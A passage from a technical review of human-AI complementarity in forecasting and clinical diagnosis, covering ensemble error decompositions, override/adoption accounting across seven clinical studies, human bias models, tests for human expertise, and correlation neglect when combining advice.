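(h − a)·w̄ < Cov(w_i, a_i − h_i),

where w̄ is the average weight on the human. The right-hand side is large when the team relies on the human mainly where the AI does worse. In the illustration the left-hand side is 0.125. The covariance is 0.10 with the smaller differences and 0.175 with the larger ones, so only the second team clears the bar. The two parties can even find the same regime harder, as long as their losses differ enough between regimes.

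Both assumptions can fail for numerical forecasts. In the running example, which has only one regime, a constant weight of one half on each loss gives a team loss of 1.22 whatever the correlation. Averaging the forecasts themselves gives 0.91 at a correlation of 0.5, which violates the second assumption because it is below both individual losses. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging gives 1.09, which is consistent with the second assumption. The first assumption still fails, because the same two individual losses produce different team losses at the two correlations.

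The gap between the two calculations has an exact formula, the ambiguity decomposition, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). For two forecasts it reads

loss of the average = (1 − w)h + wa − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are the average of the losses, and a constant weight in the theorem captures only these. The last term is the benefit of disagreement. At equal weights it is D/4, or 0.31 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.13 at 0.8, which accounts for the drop from 1.22 to 0.91 and 1.09. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof of the identity for any number of forecasts and any non-negative weights that add up to one. The identity holds for each case, before averaging over the population. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to other loss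 functions that split into bias and variance.

When the human and the AI disagree, the blend's loss is always lower than the average of their two losses. Complementarity requires it to be lower than the smaller loss too, so the reduction from disagreement must exceed the loss added by giving weight to the weaker party.

Blending can also improve probability forecasts for yes-or-no events, though the reason is less obvious. A temperature can lie between two forecasts, so their average may be closer than either. A yes-or-no outcome counts as 0 or 1 and cannot lie strictly between two probabilities, so in any single case the blend is never better than the better of the two forecasts. Ferrario uses this to prove that such blends fail his stricter case-by-case standard. But a blend can still have a lower average error across cases than either party. Suppose two events both happen, and one party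 gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 while the other gave 0.5 and 0.9. Each party has an average squared error of 0.13, while the plain average, 0.7 both times, has 0.09.

Donahue and colleagues' assumptions fit better when the team adopts one party's entire answer. If a doctor follows the AI on a random half of the cases in some regime, the team's error rate in that regime will be halfway between the doctor's and the AI's.

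They also draw a conclusion about fairness from the same assumptions. A team with complementarity must do worse in at least one regime than the human would alone. With the larger differences in the table, the loss on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the AI helped in every regime, it would have to be better than the human in every regime, and then the team could not beat the AI. Doing worse in one regime is a serious concern where the regimes correspond to groups of patients and the final decision is one party's answer. A blend of numerical forecasts can lower the loss in every regime at once, so the conclusion does not hold for complementarity in general.

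### Counting corrections in yes-or-no decisions

When the human and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final decision sides with one of them. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from a record of whether the human's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right in each case. They do not restrict how the human and the AI reach their answers or how the team combines them.

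If the team keeps any answer on which the human and the AI agree, every disagreement ends in one of four ways.

| Final decision follows | It was right to do so | It was wrong to do so |
|---|---|---|
| The human, against the AI | Correct override | Wrong override |
| The AI, against the human's first judgment | Correct adoption | Wrong adoption |

The team's decision differs from the AI's only when the human overrides it, and from the human's first judgment only when the human adopts the AI's answer. With all quantities as shares of all cases, therefore,

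- team accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides;
- team accuracy − human accuracy = correct adoptions − wrong adoptions.

Complementarity occurs exactly when both differences are positive. Campagner and colleagues call the first condition Human Correction and the second Algorithmic Correction. If the AI is more accurate than the human on average, the first condition suffices, because a team that beats the AI also beats the human. If the human is more accurate, the second suffices.

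Sometimes a team abandons a shared answer, which helps if the answer was wrong and hurts if it was right. The net harm is the share of cases in which the team abandons a shared right answer minus the share in which it abandons a shared wrong one. The general theorem is that complementarity occurs exactly when both differences above exceed the net harm.

These conditions are bookkeeping, and they hold for any data whatever. They cannot predict complementarity before the outcomes are known, but they do show which kind of mistake cost a team its advantage. They also show how good a person has to be at telling when the AI is wrong. Let n_H be the number of disagreements in which the human's first answer was right, and n_A the number in which the AI was right. Suppose the human sticks with the first answer at a rate k_H when it is right and k_A when it is wrong. The team beats the AI if

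k_H / k_A > n_A / n_H.

A person who cannot tell the two kinds of disagreement apart has k_H = k_A. They beat the AI only if n_H is larger than n_A, and beat their own first judgments only if n_A is larger than n_H. These conditions cannot both hold, so settling a fixed share of disagreements in the human's favour at random never produces complementarity. This is another form of the constant-weight theorem of Donahue and colleagues.

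By the same inequality, "appropriate reliance", a common goal in the design of AI advice, does not guarantee complementarity. Campagner and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if people adopt correct advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they adopt it. Suppose the AI is right in 300 disagreements and the human in 100. A person who adopts the AI's answer in 180 of the 300 and keeps their first answer in 80 of the 100 meets both conditions. But this person overrides the AI wrongly 120 times and correctly only 80 times, so the team is less accurate than the AI alone.

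A fixed rule can still succeed if its output depends on the answers given. Campagner and colleagues discuss a rule that reports a disease only when both parties do. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, each party detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, and their errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy. Among 1,000 patients, each party alone makes 110 errors (20 missed patients and 90 false alarms), while the rule makes 45 (36 missed patients and 9 false alarms). The rule works because, as in the earlier rare-disease example, most people with a single flag are healthy. If half of all patients were sick, the same rule would make 185 errors, against 150 for either party alone. A fixed rule may be excellent for one joint distribution and harmful for another, and Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a no-free-lunch theorem that limits what any such rule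 can guarantee across all joint distributions.

### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied this accounting to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Three come from one project with 274 medical professionals across Europe, who assessed endoscopy cases for bleeding potential, inflammatory lesions and the activity of ulcerative colitis. The others covered knee scans (12 radiologists), heart tracings (21 medical professionals), spinal X-rays (7 orthopaedists) and videos of colorectal lesions (21 endoscopists).

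| Study | Human | AI | Final | Overrides, correct / wrong | Adoptions, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
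| Colorectal videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

All seven teams beat the clinicians' first judgments, but only the last three also beat the AI. In the first four, wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones. The X-ray study has the largest gain, but it is also one of the smallest studies, with 7 orthopaedists and 12 images. Its clinicians gave up a right answer they shared with the AI 16 times and a wrong one 10 times. This net harm of 6 decisions was small compared with the 36 they gained from overriding the AI and the 33 they gained from adopting its answer.

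In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. This agrees with the pattern in the large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Campagner and colleagues call it a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage can prevent complementarity by making the human less willing or able to correct the AI.

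The counts show the same pattern but don't support this explanation of it. When clinicians in the four failed studies were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 85% to 91% of cases, compared with 64%, 78% and 90% in the successful studies. There is therefore no sign that a stronger AI made people give in more easily. The larger problem was that clinicians rejected good advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their answer in 59% to 84% of cases in the failed studies, compared with 23% in the colorectal study and 19% in the X-ray study.

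In the remaining success, the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians rejected correct advice 66% of the time, about as often as those in the failed studies. The study still succeeded because its clinicians were right in more of the disagreements than the AI was (n_A/n_H = 0.8), so even a modest ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones was enough. For the heart tracings the ratio was 2.1, so clinicians had to be more than twice as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, but they were only about 1.5 times as likely. A stronger AI therefore raises the standard that a human must meet, even if the human's behaviour does not change.

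Campagner and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down or make them commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. But the clinicians in these studies had already committed to a judgment, and most of the failures involved sticking too closely to it. Campagner and colleagues also suggest showing how reliable the AI is on the particular case, which fits the problem better because it could help people keep right answers and drop wrong ones.

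They also attribute success to uncorrelated human and AI errors, but the counts show that low correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary. In the knee study, the correlation between human and AI errors, with each answer scored as right or wrong, was only about 0.04, but the final decisions were worse than the AI's. In the colorectal study, the correlation was about 0.36, and the final decisions beat both the humans and the AI by at least three percentage points.

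The comparison between studies has other weaknesses. All four failures used a simulated AI, whereas two of the three successes used a real one, so the groups differ in more than the size of the AI's advantage. The final decision was also a second look at the case. In the ulcerative colitis study, the final decisions included 70 more correct answers than the first judgments. Clinicians gained a net 33 of these by switching to the AI's answer. The other 37 come from cases where the first judgment and the AI were both right or both wrong, and some of those clinicians might have changed their minds without any advice. A control group that reconsidered its diagnoses without an AI would show how many.

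## Bias in the human's own judgment

The forecaster in the running example makes errors that average out to zero, but many people make errors that don't. Before they see any AI advice, they may expect every day to be warmer than it turns out, state more certainty than their evidence supports, or overlook part of a scan. The harm from such a bias depends mostly on whether someone who knew about it could recover the person's information from the biased judgment.

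### Four kinds of bias

The simplest bias is a constant shift. If the forecaster's predictions are always B degrees too warm, subtracting B from each one removes the bias.

Overconfidence and underconfidence distort how strongly people state a judgment. Suppose a doctor always squares the odds. When the evidence supports a 75% chance of disease (odds of 3 to 1), the doctor states 90% (9 to 1). Anyone who knows this habit can take the square root of the stated odds and recover the 75%. Without that correction, a rule of following the more confident party can pick the one with weaker evidence. If a calibrated AI is 80% sure that the patient is healthy, the rule picks the doctor, whose evidence supports only 75%.

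A bias can also vary with the case or group. A forecaster who is one degree too warm in winter and one degree too cold in summer has an average error of zero over the year, so subtracting the average error changes nothing. A rule that uses the season can correct both halves of the year. For a rule that ignores the season, the bias is extra noise. With equal weights and an error correlation of 0.5, it raises the loss from 0.91 to 1.16, and no weighted average gets below 1.125. Bias can also vary with the forecasting horizon. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), three older language models predicted a random series almost rationally in the short term but with clear biases further ahead, a pattern also known from human participants.

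Finally, some biases remove information from the judgment. If a doctor sorts patients only into "low risk" and "high risk", or ignores a blood test, no formula can recover the missing information from the doctor's judgment. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that people are worse than machine-learning systems at perceiving small numerical differences, which also loses information.

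A person with biased judgment can still be useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the sum of two independent quantities, X and U. An algorithm is given only X. An expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative, counts +1 or −1 for each, and reports the total plus some random noise. Suppose that X, U and the noise are all standard normal and that nothing else affects the outcome. The algorithm then has a squared-error loss of 1, while the expert's loss is 1.81, or 1.15 after the best linear rescaling. But the expert's report contains information about U, which the algorithm lacks, so the best rule for combining the report with X has a loss of about 0.65. If the expert had registered exact values, with the same noise, that loss would have been 0.50.

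### What the optimal rule can undo

Suppose human judgment is biased but the other assumptions behind the optimal rule hold. The joint distribution describes the judgments people actually give, so anyone who knows it also knows the bias. If the forecaster's predictions are always B degrees too warm, the optimal rule subtracts B. It can likewise undo any known distortion that turns different judgments into different reports, such as the doctor's squared odds, so any rule for the original judgments can still be used. The lowest achievable loss and the AI's marginal value therefore stay the same.

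The remaining premises matter more once the judgment is biased. A user who does not know the bias B must estimate it from past errors. With 25 past cases, subtracting the average error and then using equal weights adds only 0.01 to the expected loss. But correcting separately for each season or type of patient requires enough past cases of each. If advice changes the bias, a correction learned from judgments made without advice will be wrong.

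When human judgments lose information, for example by being reported coarsely, the lowest loss that any decision rule can achieve usually rises and never falls. This is because a user with the original judgments could coarsen them and apply the same rule. The loss may not rise if the AI supplies the missing information. If a doctor ignores a blood test that the AI reads, the pair may perform just as well, and the AI is worth more to this doctor than to a more careful one.

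### A constant bias under equal weights

Suppose the team always uses the plain average and nobody corrects the forecaster's bias, B. The average contains half of the bias, so at an error correlation of 0.5 its loss is 0.91 + B²/4, compared with 1 + B² for the forecaster alone and still 1.44 for the model alone. A constant bias does not change the correlation, which describes how the errors vary around their averages.

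| Bias B | Forecaster | Model | Average, correlation 0.5 | Average, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.44 | 1.91 | 2.09 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the average beats the forecaster whatever the bias, but it beats the model only until B reaches about 1.46. Subtracting B from the forecaster's prediction before averaging brings the loss back to 0.91. Changing the weights helps much less. At B = 1, the best weight on the model is 0.625, which lowers the loss only from 1.16 to 1.125.

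At a correlation of 0.8, the average does not beat an unbiased forecaster, but it achieves complementarity when B is between about 0.35 and 1.18. The team's forecasts get worse as B grows, but the forecaster's own get worse faster, and complementarity compares the team with the uncorrected forecaster. Some of the complementarity in an experiment could therefore disappear if someone corrected the human's bias. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected average beats a corrected forecaster, whose loss is 1, only when B is below 0.6.

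These figures are for an unbiased model. Equal biases in opposite directions cancel when averaged, but if the model and the forecaster both predict one degree too warm, their average is also one degree too warm. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 language models and found that 14 were too optimistic when they had to infer a probability, and the other two were too pessimistic. An optimistic planner who averages their own estimate with one from any of those 14 should not expect the optimism to cancel out.

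### Bias, information and noise

Knowing how much of a forecaster's error is bias helps in choosing a correction. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model, BIN, that separates bias, information and noise. The paper introduces the model with a game in which people estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without further information, the right answer is 0.25.

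- Someone who sees the first toss predicts 0 or 0.5, depending on the result. This variation reflects information.
- Someone who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time predicts 0.36. This is bias.
- Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also predicts 0 or 0.5, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is noise.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden score Z* that sums up everything relevant, including facts that nobody can know yet. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading Z of this score. Both are normally distributed, and Z* has variance 1. Then

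- bias is μ = E[Z] − E[Z*];
- information is γ = Cov(Z, Z*), which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight);
- noise is δ = Var(Z) − γ.

The forecaster converts Z into a probability as though μ and δ were zero. Satopää and colleagues need this assumption because forecasters who knew their own bias and noise would already have corrected for them, and neither would be detectable in the forecasts. They show that corrected forecasts are equivalent to unbiased, noise-free ones with information γ²/(γ + δ). This formula does not include μ, so a known bias does not reduce the information in the corrected forecasts, but noise does.

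The model counts overconfidence as noise because both make forecasts too extreme, but the formula still distinguishes systematic overconfidence from random error. For example, if a noise-free forecaster with information of 0.2 doubles every deviation of Z from its average, the model records information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4. The formula then gives 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, which is all of the forecaster's original information.

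Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, part of a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The table compares forecasts by untrained individuals with those by "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters each year, who then worked in teams. All the forecasts compared were made 30 days before the outcome. A positive bias means overestimating the chance that the status quo will change.

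| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias μ | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information γ | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise δ | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Information left after correction | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The fourth row, which follows from the formula, shows that a correction helps little when judgments are noisy. Across the groups they compared, Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing noise would cut the Brier score by about 50%, and that removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut it by about 25%. They acknowledge that the noise term may include systematic effects that the model leaves out. One such effect would be a bias that varies between types of question, which a rule that takes the type into account could correct. Noise that no rule can correct may therefore account for less than the estimated 50%.

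*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averages of forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the same decomposition to a language model in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five scoring rules as rewards, and tested each version on 965 further questions. The Brier score fell from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. As a percentage of the untrained model's estimated score, lower bias improved the score by 3.7% to 6.6% and better information by 1.3% to 3.7%, while the effect of changes in noise ranged from a loss of 1.6% to a gain of 2.6%. Bias reduction contributed the most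 under every reward, though under one of them better information contributed almost as much.

For untrained people who worked alone in the tournament, by contrast, a tutorial on probability helped almost entirely by reducing noise. These figures describe what each kind of training improved, not which errors remained, so they don't establish that people and language models have complementary weaknesses. Turtel and colleagues also studied only one base model, mostly with one training run per reward, and left the comparison with human forecasters to future work.

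### Testing whether the human adds information

Correcting a biased judgment for use with an AI is worthwhile only if the human knows something that the AI does not. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues propose a test for this that does not require a model of the human's bias. The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same recorded inputs X, the human's prediction is independent of the outcome.

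1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the human's two predictions, then compute the human's loss on the altered data.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Count how often the altered data give a loss as low as the real data. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

Under the null hypothesis that the human knows nothing beyond X, swapping their predictions for two cases with the same X should not tend to raise the loss. For a yes-or-no outcome under squared error, rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence that the human adds value to any algorithm that uses only X. Complementarity also requires the AI to add something to what the human knows.

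Alur and colleagues tested emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score with nine inputs. By accuracy alone, the score did better than the physicians. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with almost the same sensitivity (98%, against 99% for the physicians).

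The test nevertheless found strong evidence of extra information. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2 (p < 0.001). In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, often because the physicians had admitted both patients. The p-value therefore does not indicate that the information would improve many decisions.

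The outcome measure may also be flawed, because it included urgent treatment in hospital as an adverse event, and admitted patients have more opportunity to receive such treatment. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a specialist rather than the emergency physician usually decided on treatment, and because they also counted deaths and readmissions within 30 days.

The test does not require the human to be accurate, calibrated or consistent. It requires only a record of past decisions that did not cause the outcomes, provided the paired cases are identical. If the cases are only similar, the test also assumes that the human treats similar cases similarly. An expert who drew a sharp line between two nearly identical blood-pressure readings could appear to have private information without having any.

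### Human judgment where the algorithm cannot tell cases apart

Physicians add something, but a hospital still needs to know for which patients to consult them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical values on the nine inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of people, too few to show where the physicians were reliable.

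*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) solves this by grouping cases that no available algorithm can usefully distinguish, even if their inputs differ. The user first chooses a class of models feasible for the task. A set of cases is α-indistinguishable if the absolute covariance between the outcome and the prediction of any model in the class is at most α within the set. The method divides all cases into such subsets. In each subset, it fits a straight line to past cases to predict the outcome from the human's judgment alone. For the bleeding patients, with simple decision trees as the class of models, this reduced more than 5,000 possible input combinations to seven subsets.

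The guarantee applies to outcomes Y and human predictions Ŷ between 0 and 1. For every subset k and every model f in the class,

loss of the fitted line + 4·Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ loss of f + 2α,

where both losses are mean squared errors within the subset. The proof takes three steps.

1. Because the covariance between f and the outcome is at most α, the loss of f is at least Var_k(Y) − 2α.
2. The fitted line has a loss of Var_k(Y) − Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)²/Var_k(Ŷ).
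3. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the line's loss is at most Var_k(Y) − 4·Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)².

Suppose that 40% of the patients in a subset are sick and that the algorithms cannot tell them apart (α = 0). No algorithm in the class can then have a loss below 0.24. A doctor flags 60% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The fitted line assigns flagged patients a 57% probability of being sick and the others 28%, and its loss is 0.219. The doctor's flags would be just as useful if they were coded as 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 1 and 0, because the line maps them to the observed frequencies.

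This is close to a guarantee of complementarity. The human's unaltered prediction is one of the lines the method could choose, so the fitted lines never do worse than the human. They do strictly better unless the human's predictions already follow the best line in every subset. They also beat every model in the class if the human's judgment covaries enough with the outcome to outweigh the 2α. This result assumes that the user knows the subsets and the best lines exactly, but with limited data both contain estimation error.

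The main medical test concerned atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays and found no significant difference in overall performance. They then examined the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms had classified as positive. The algorithms could not distinguish among these patients, whereas the radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those without the condition but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those with it. All three radiologists' predictions correlated better with outcomes on this subset than any algorithm's did. Two of the four other conditions in the dataset gave similar results, and the other two had too few cases to tell.

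How much a radiologist's input helps with these patients depends on the loss. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms, which predicted it for all of them, were right 106 times. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. If every error counts the same, handing these patients to a radiologist would gain almost nothing. The radiologists' readings improve probability forecasts more. Fitting a line to the first radiologist's readings gives a 79% chance of disease for the patients that radiologist flagged and 49% for the rest. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.203 to 0.187, though the error was measured on the same patients used for fitting. The reference diagnoses were the majority votes of five other radiologists, so some of the human advantage may come from reading habits that radiologists share.

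Under this method, unlike the test for expertise, a human can also get credit for merely reading the recorded inputs better than the chosen models do. The radiologists saw only the X-rays that the algorithms saw, so a stronger class of models might make their contribution unnecessary.

A constant shift or steady exaggeration in the human's judgment does not affect the method. A bias that differs between subsets does no harm either, because each subset has its own fitted line. Coarse answers are acceptable, although the line cannot recover the information they omit. If the human writes free-text notes, a program must first convert the text into a number that no linear rescaling could noticeably improve. Any calibrated conversion meets this condition. The human's judgment must vary with the outcome within a subset, and must continue to do so in the same way after the lines have been fitted.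 A bias that changes from case to case within a subset weakens this relationship, so the fitted line gives the judgment less weight.

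## Double counting of evidence the human and the AI share

A person with sound judgment can still combine it badly with an AI's. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection because of a blood test, and an AI using the same test suggests one too. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, the test counts twice and the doctor becomes too certain. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It can make people decide worse with good advice than with none, which can't happen under the optimal rule.

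### The benefit of advice and the behavioural penalty

Amin and colleagues prove an exact formula for what such mistakes cost. Let h* be the expected loss of a human who works alone and makes the best possible use of what he or she knows, and let t be the expected loss of the same human with the AI. Then

h* − t = v(A|H) − E[L(δ*, δ)],

where v(A|H) is the AI's marginal value, δ* is the decision the optimal rule would make in a given case, and δ is the decision the human makes. L(δ*, δ) is the loss δ would have if δ* were the truth, and its average over all cases is the behavioural penalty. Advice makes the human worse off exactly when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

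For squared error, the proof starts by splitting the assisted human's error, Y − δ, into the sum of Y − δ* and δ* − δ. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. Since δ* is the average of Y given both H and A, Y − δ* averages to zero for any values of H and A, so the cross term vanishes on average. This leaves the assisted human with a loss of t = o + E[(δ* − δ)²], where o is the loss of the optimal rule. The marginal value is h* − o, so subtracting t from h* gives the formula.

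The theorem also covers log loss, which scores a probability forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. More generally, it covers the Bregman losses, a family in which the best prediction is always the average outcome given the available information. The error rate is not a Bregman loss. For it, t − o still measures how much misusing the advice increases the loss, but is no longer an average distance between two decisions. If a doctor states a 90% probability of disease when the evidence supports 70%, the misstatement adds 0.04 to the expected squared error. If the doctor treats everyone above 50%, the same misstatement changes no decision and adds nothing to the error rate.

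The benchmark h* assumes that the human alone is already optimal. For a person who is biased when working alone, with actual loss h, the formula needs a further term:

h − t = (h − h*) + v(A|H) − behavioural penalty.

For the forecaster who is always one degree too warm, averaging with the model at an error correlation of 0.5 lowered the loss from 2 to 1.16. This reduction of 0.84 equals the bias the forecaster had alone (1) plus the marginal value (0.129) minus the penalty (0.289). The advice seems to do harm when the new loss is compared with h* = 1 instead of the forecaster's actual loss of 2.

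### A model of shared cues

To work out the penalty from correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues model where the shared evidence comes from. The truth Y has a normal prior distribution, which describes what everyone knows before looking at the case. There are many equally informative cues about Y, with independent errors. The human has seen some of these cues and the AI has processed some, and the two sets may overlap. H is the average of the human's cues, and A is the average of the AI's.

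The model measures the quality of information by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Precision is proportional to the number of cues, so an AI with twice as many cues has twice the precision. The precisions of the prior, the human and the AI are τ₀, τ_H and τ_A.

Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. If an AI has ten cues and a doctor has those ten and ninety others, the overlap is 1, even though the AI has only a tenth of the doctor's cues.

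Researchers can't count cues in practice, but they can estimate the overlap from past cases because it equals the covariance of the two errors divided by the variance of the human's error. In the running example, the overlap is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 at an error correlation of 0.5, and 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 at a correlation of 0.8.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the human's and the AI's evidence depends mostly on the field of work and stays roughly constant as the AI improves. If the AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool of accessible ones, the share already familiar to the human stays steady as the AI picks up more. They acknowledge that the overlap can change if the AI gains access to new kinds of data or if people start paying attention to different things. Both seem likely over a few years, so the overlap is best treated as roughly constant only in the short run.

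### The loss under correlation neglect

The human in this model knows the prior and both precisions, and makes only one mistake, which is to assume that the human's and the AI's errors are independent. Such a person weights each source by its precision:

δ = (τ₀μ₀ + τ_H·H + τ_A·A) / T, with T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A,

where μ₀ is the prior's best guess. The error of this prediction is the sum of three errors, each multiplied by its precision and divided by T. A source with precision τ has an error variance of 1/τ, so it contributes τ²/τ = τ to the variance of the sum, before the division by T². Together the three contribute T. If the errors really were independent, the loss would be T/T² = 1/T. But the human's and the AI's errors have covariance λ/τ_H, which adds 2 × τ_H × τ_A × λ/τ_H = 2λτ_A. The expected loss is therefore

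t = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the loss the human expects, so a person who neglects correlation is also too confident in the result. The second term is larger than the behavioural penalty because it also includes the loss from having less new information than the human thinks, and even an optimal user would incur that loss.

In this example, the prior and the human each have a precision of 1, and the overlap is 2/3. If each cue has a precision of 1/30, the human has 30 cues. The table compares three AI systems of increasing quality.

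| | AI precision 0.5 | AI precision 1 | AI precision 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's cues (already known to the human) | 15 (10) | 30 (20) | 36 (24) |
| Loss of the human alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss of the AI alone | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| Loss of the human with the AI | 0.507 | 0.481 | 0.469 |
| Loss of the optimal rule | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.438 |
| Marginal value of the AI | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
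| Behavioural penalty | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The weakest AI makes the human perform slightly worse, although an optimal user would benefit from it. The second produces complementarity. The third also helps the human, but the AI alone does better than the two together. The penalty from misuse grows with the AI's marginal value.

With the weakest AI, the human gives the prior a weight of 0.40, their own evidence 0.40 and the AI 0.20. The optimal weights are 0.48, 0.41 and 0.10. The extra weight on the AI comes almost entirely from the prior. A doctor who neglects the correlation between their own evidence and the AI's gives too little weight to how common the disease is, because two agreeing opinions look like stronger evidence than they are.

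### When advice helps and when the AI does better alone

Comparing the losses gives three conditions.

- The human does better with the AI than without it if τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).
- The AI alone does better than the human alone if τ_A > τ_H.
- The AI alone does better than the human with the AI if 2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) > τ_H·T.

When the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side of the first condition is negative, so any AI helps. For example, a very weak AI's precision lowers the term 1/T by about τ_A/(τ₀ + τ_H)², while the overlap term adds about 2λ times that amount. The decrease is larger than the increase only if 2λ is below 1, which means that more than half of the AI's cues are new to the human.

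Complementarity also becomes impossible above a second level of overlap, ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.75 when the prior and the human are equally precise. The two levels give three patterns as AI precision rises.

| Overlap | Most accurate option as AI precision rises |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Human with AI, then AI alone |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Human alone, then human with AI, then AI alone |
| Above 0.75 | Human alone, then AI alone |

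The example with an overlap of 2/3 follows the middle pattern. Advice starts to help at an AI precision of 0.67, and using the AI alone becomes the best option at 1.11.

The running example has no prior information, and the model's precision is 1/1.44, or 0.69. A forecaster who neglects correlation would weight the two forecasts by their track records, giving 0.59 to their own and 0.41 to the model's. At an error correlation of 0.5, these weights give a loss of 0.880, close to the optimal 0.871. At 0.8 the loss is 1.055, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the model. The forecaster knows exactly how accurate both parties are, so accuracy records alone do not prevent double counting.

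### Whether automation is inevitable

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "inevitable" as AI improves, if people continue to neglect correlation. They argue that for any positive overlap in evidence, there is a level of AI precision above which the AI alone beats both the human alone and the human with the AI. The algebra is correct, but the AI might never reach that level of precision.

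In their own model, the AI can reach only some of the cues. A doctor may notice how a patient walks into the room, for example, and no record contains it. The AI's precision therefore has a ceiling, and the threshold for automation may lie above it. To see when it does, let q be the share of the human's evidence that the AI also has, which equals λτ_A/τ_H. The condition for the AI alone to beat the assisted human can then be rewritten as

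q > ½ × (1 + τ_H/(τ₀ + τ_A)).

The right-hand side is always above one half. So if the AI can access at most half of the human's evidence, the assisted human outperforms the AI alone, no matter how many other cues the AI collects and even though the human double-counts.

Suppose that the prior and the human again each have precision 1, that the AI can reach 40% of the human's cues, and that the overlap is 0.2. The AI's precision can then rise to at most 2, which is below the threshold of about 3.1. At a precision of 2, the AI alone has a loss of 0.333 and the human with the AI has a loss of 0.300, so complementarity persists without any change in the human's behaviour.

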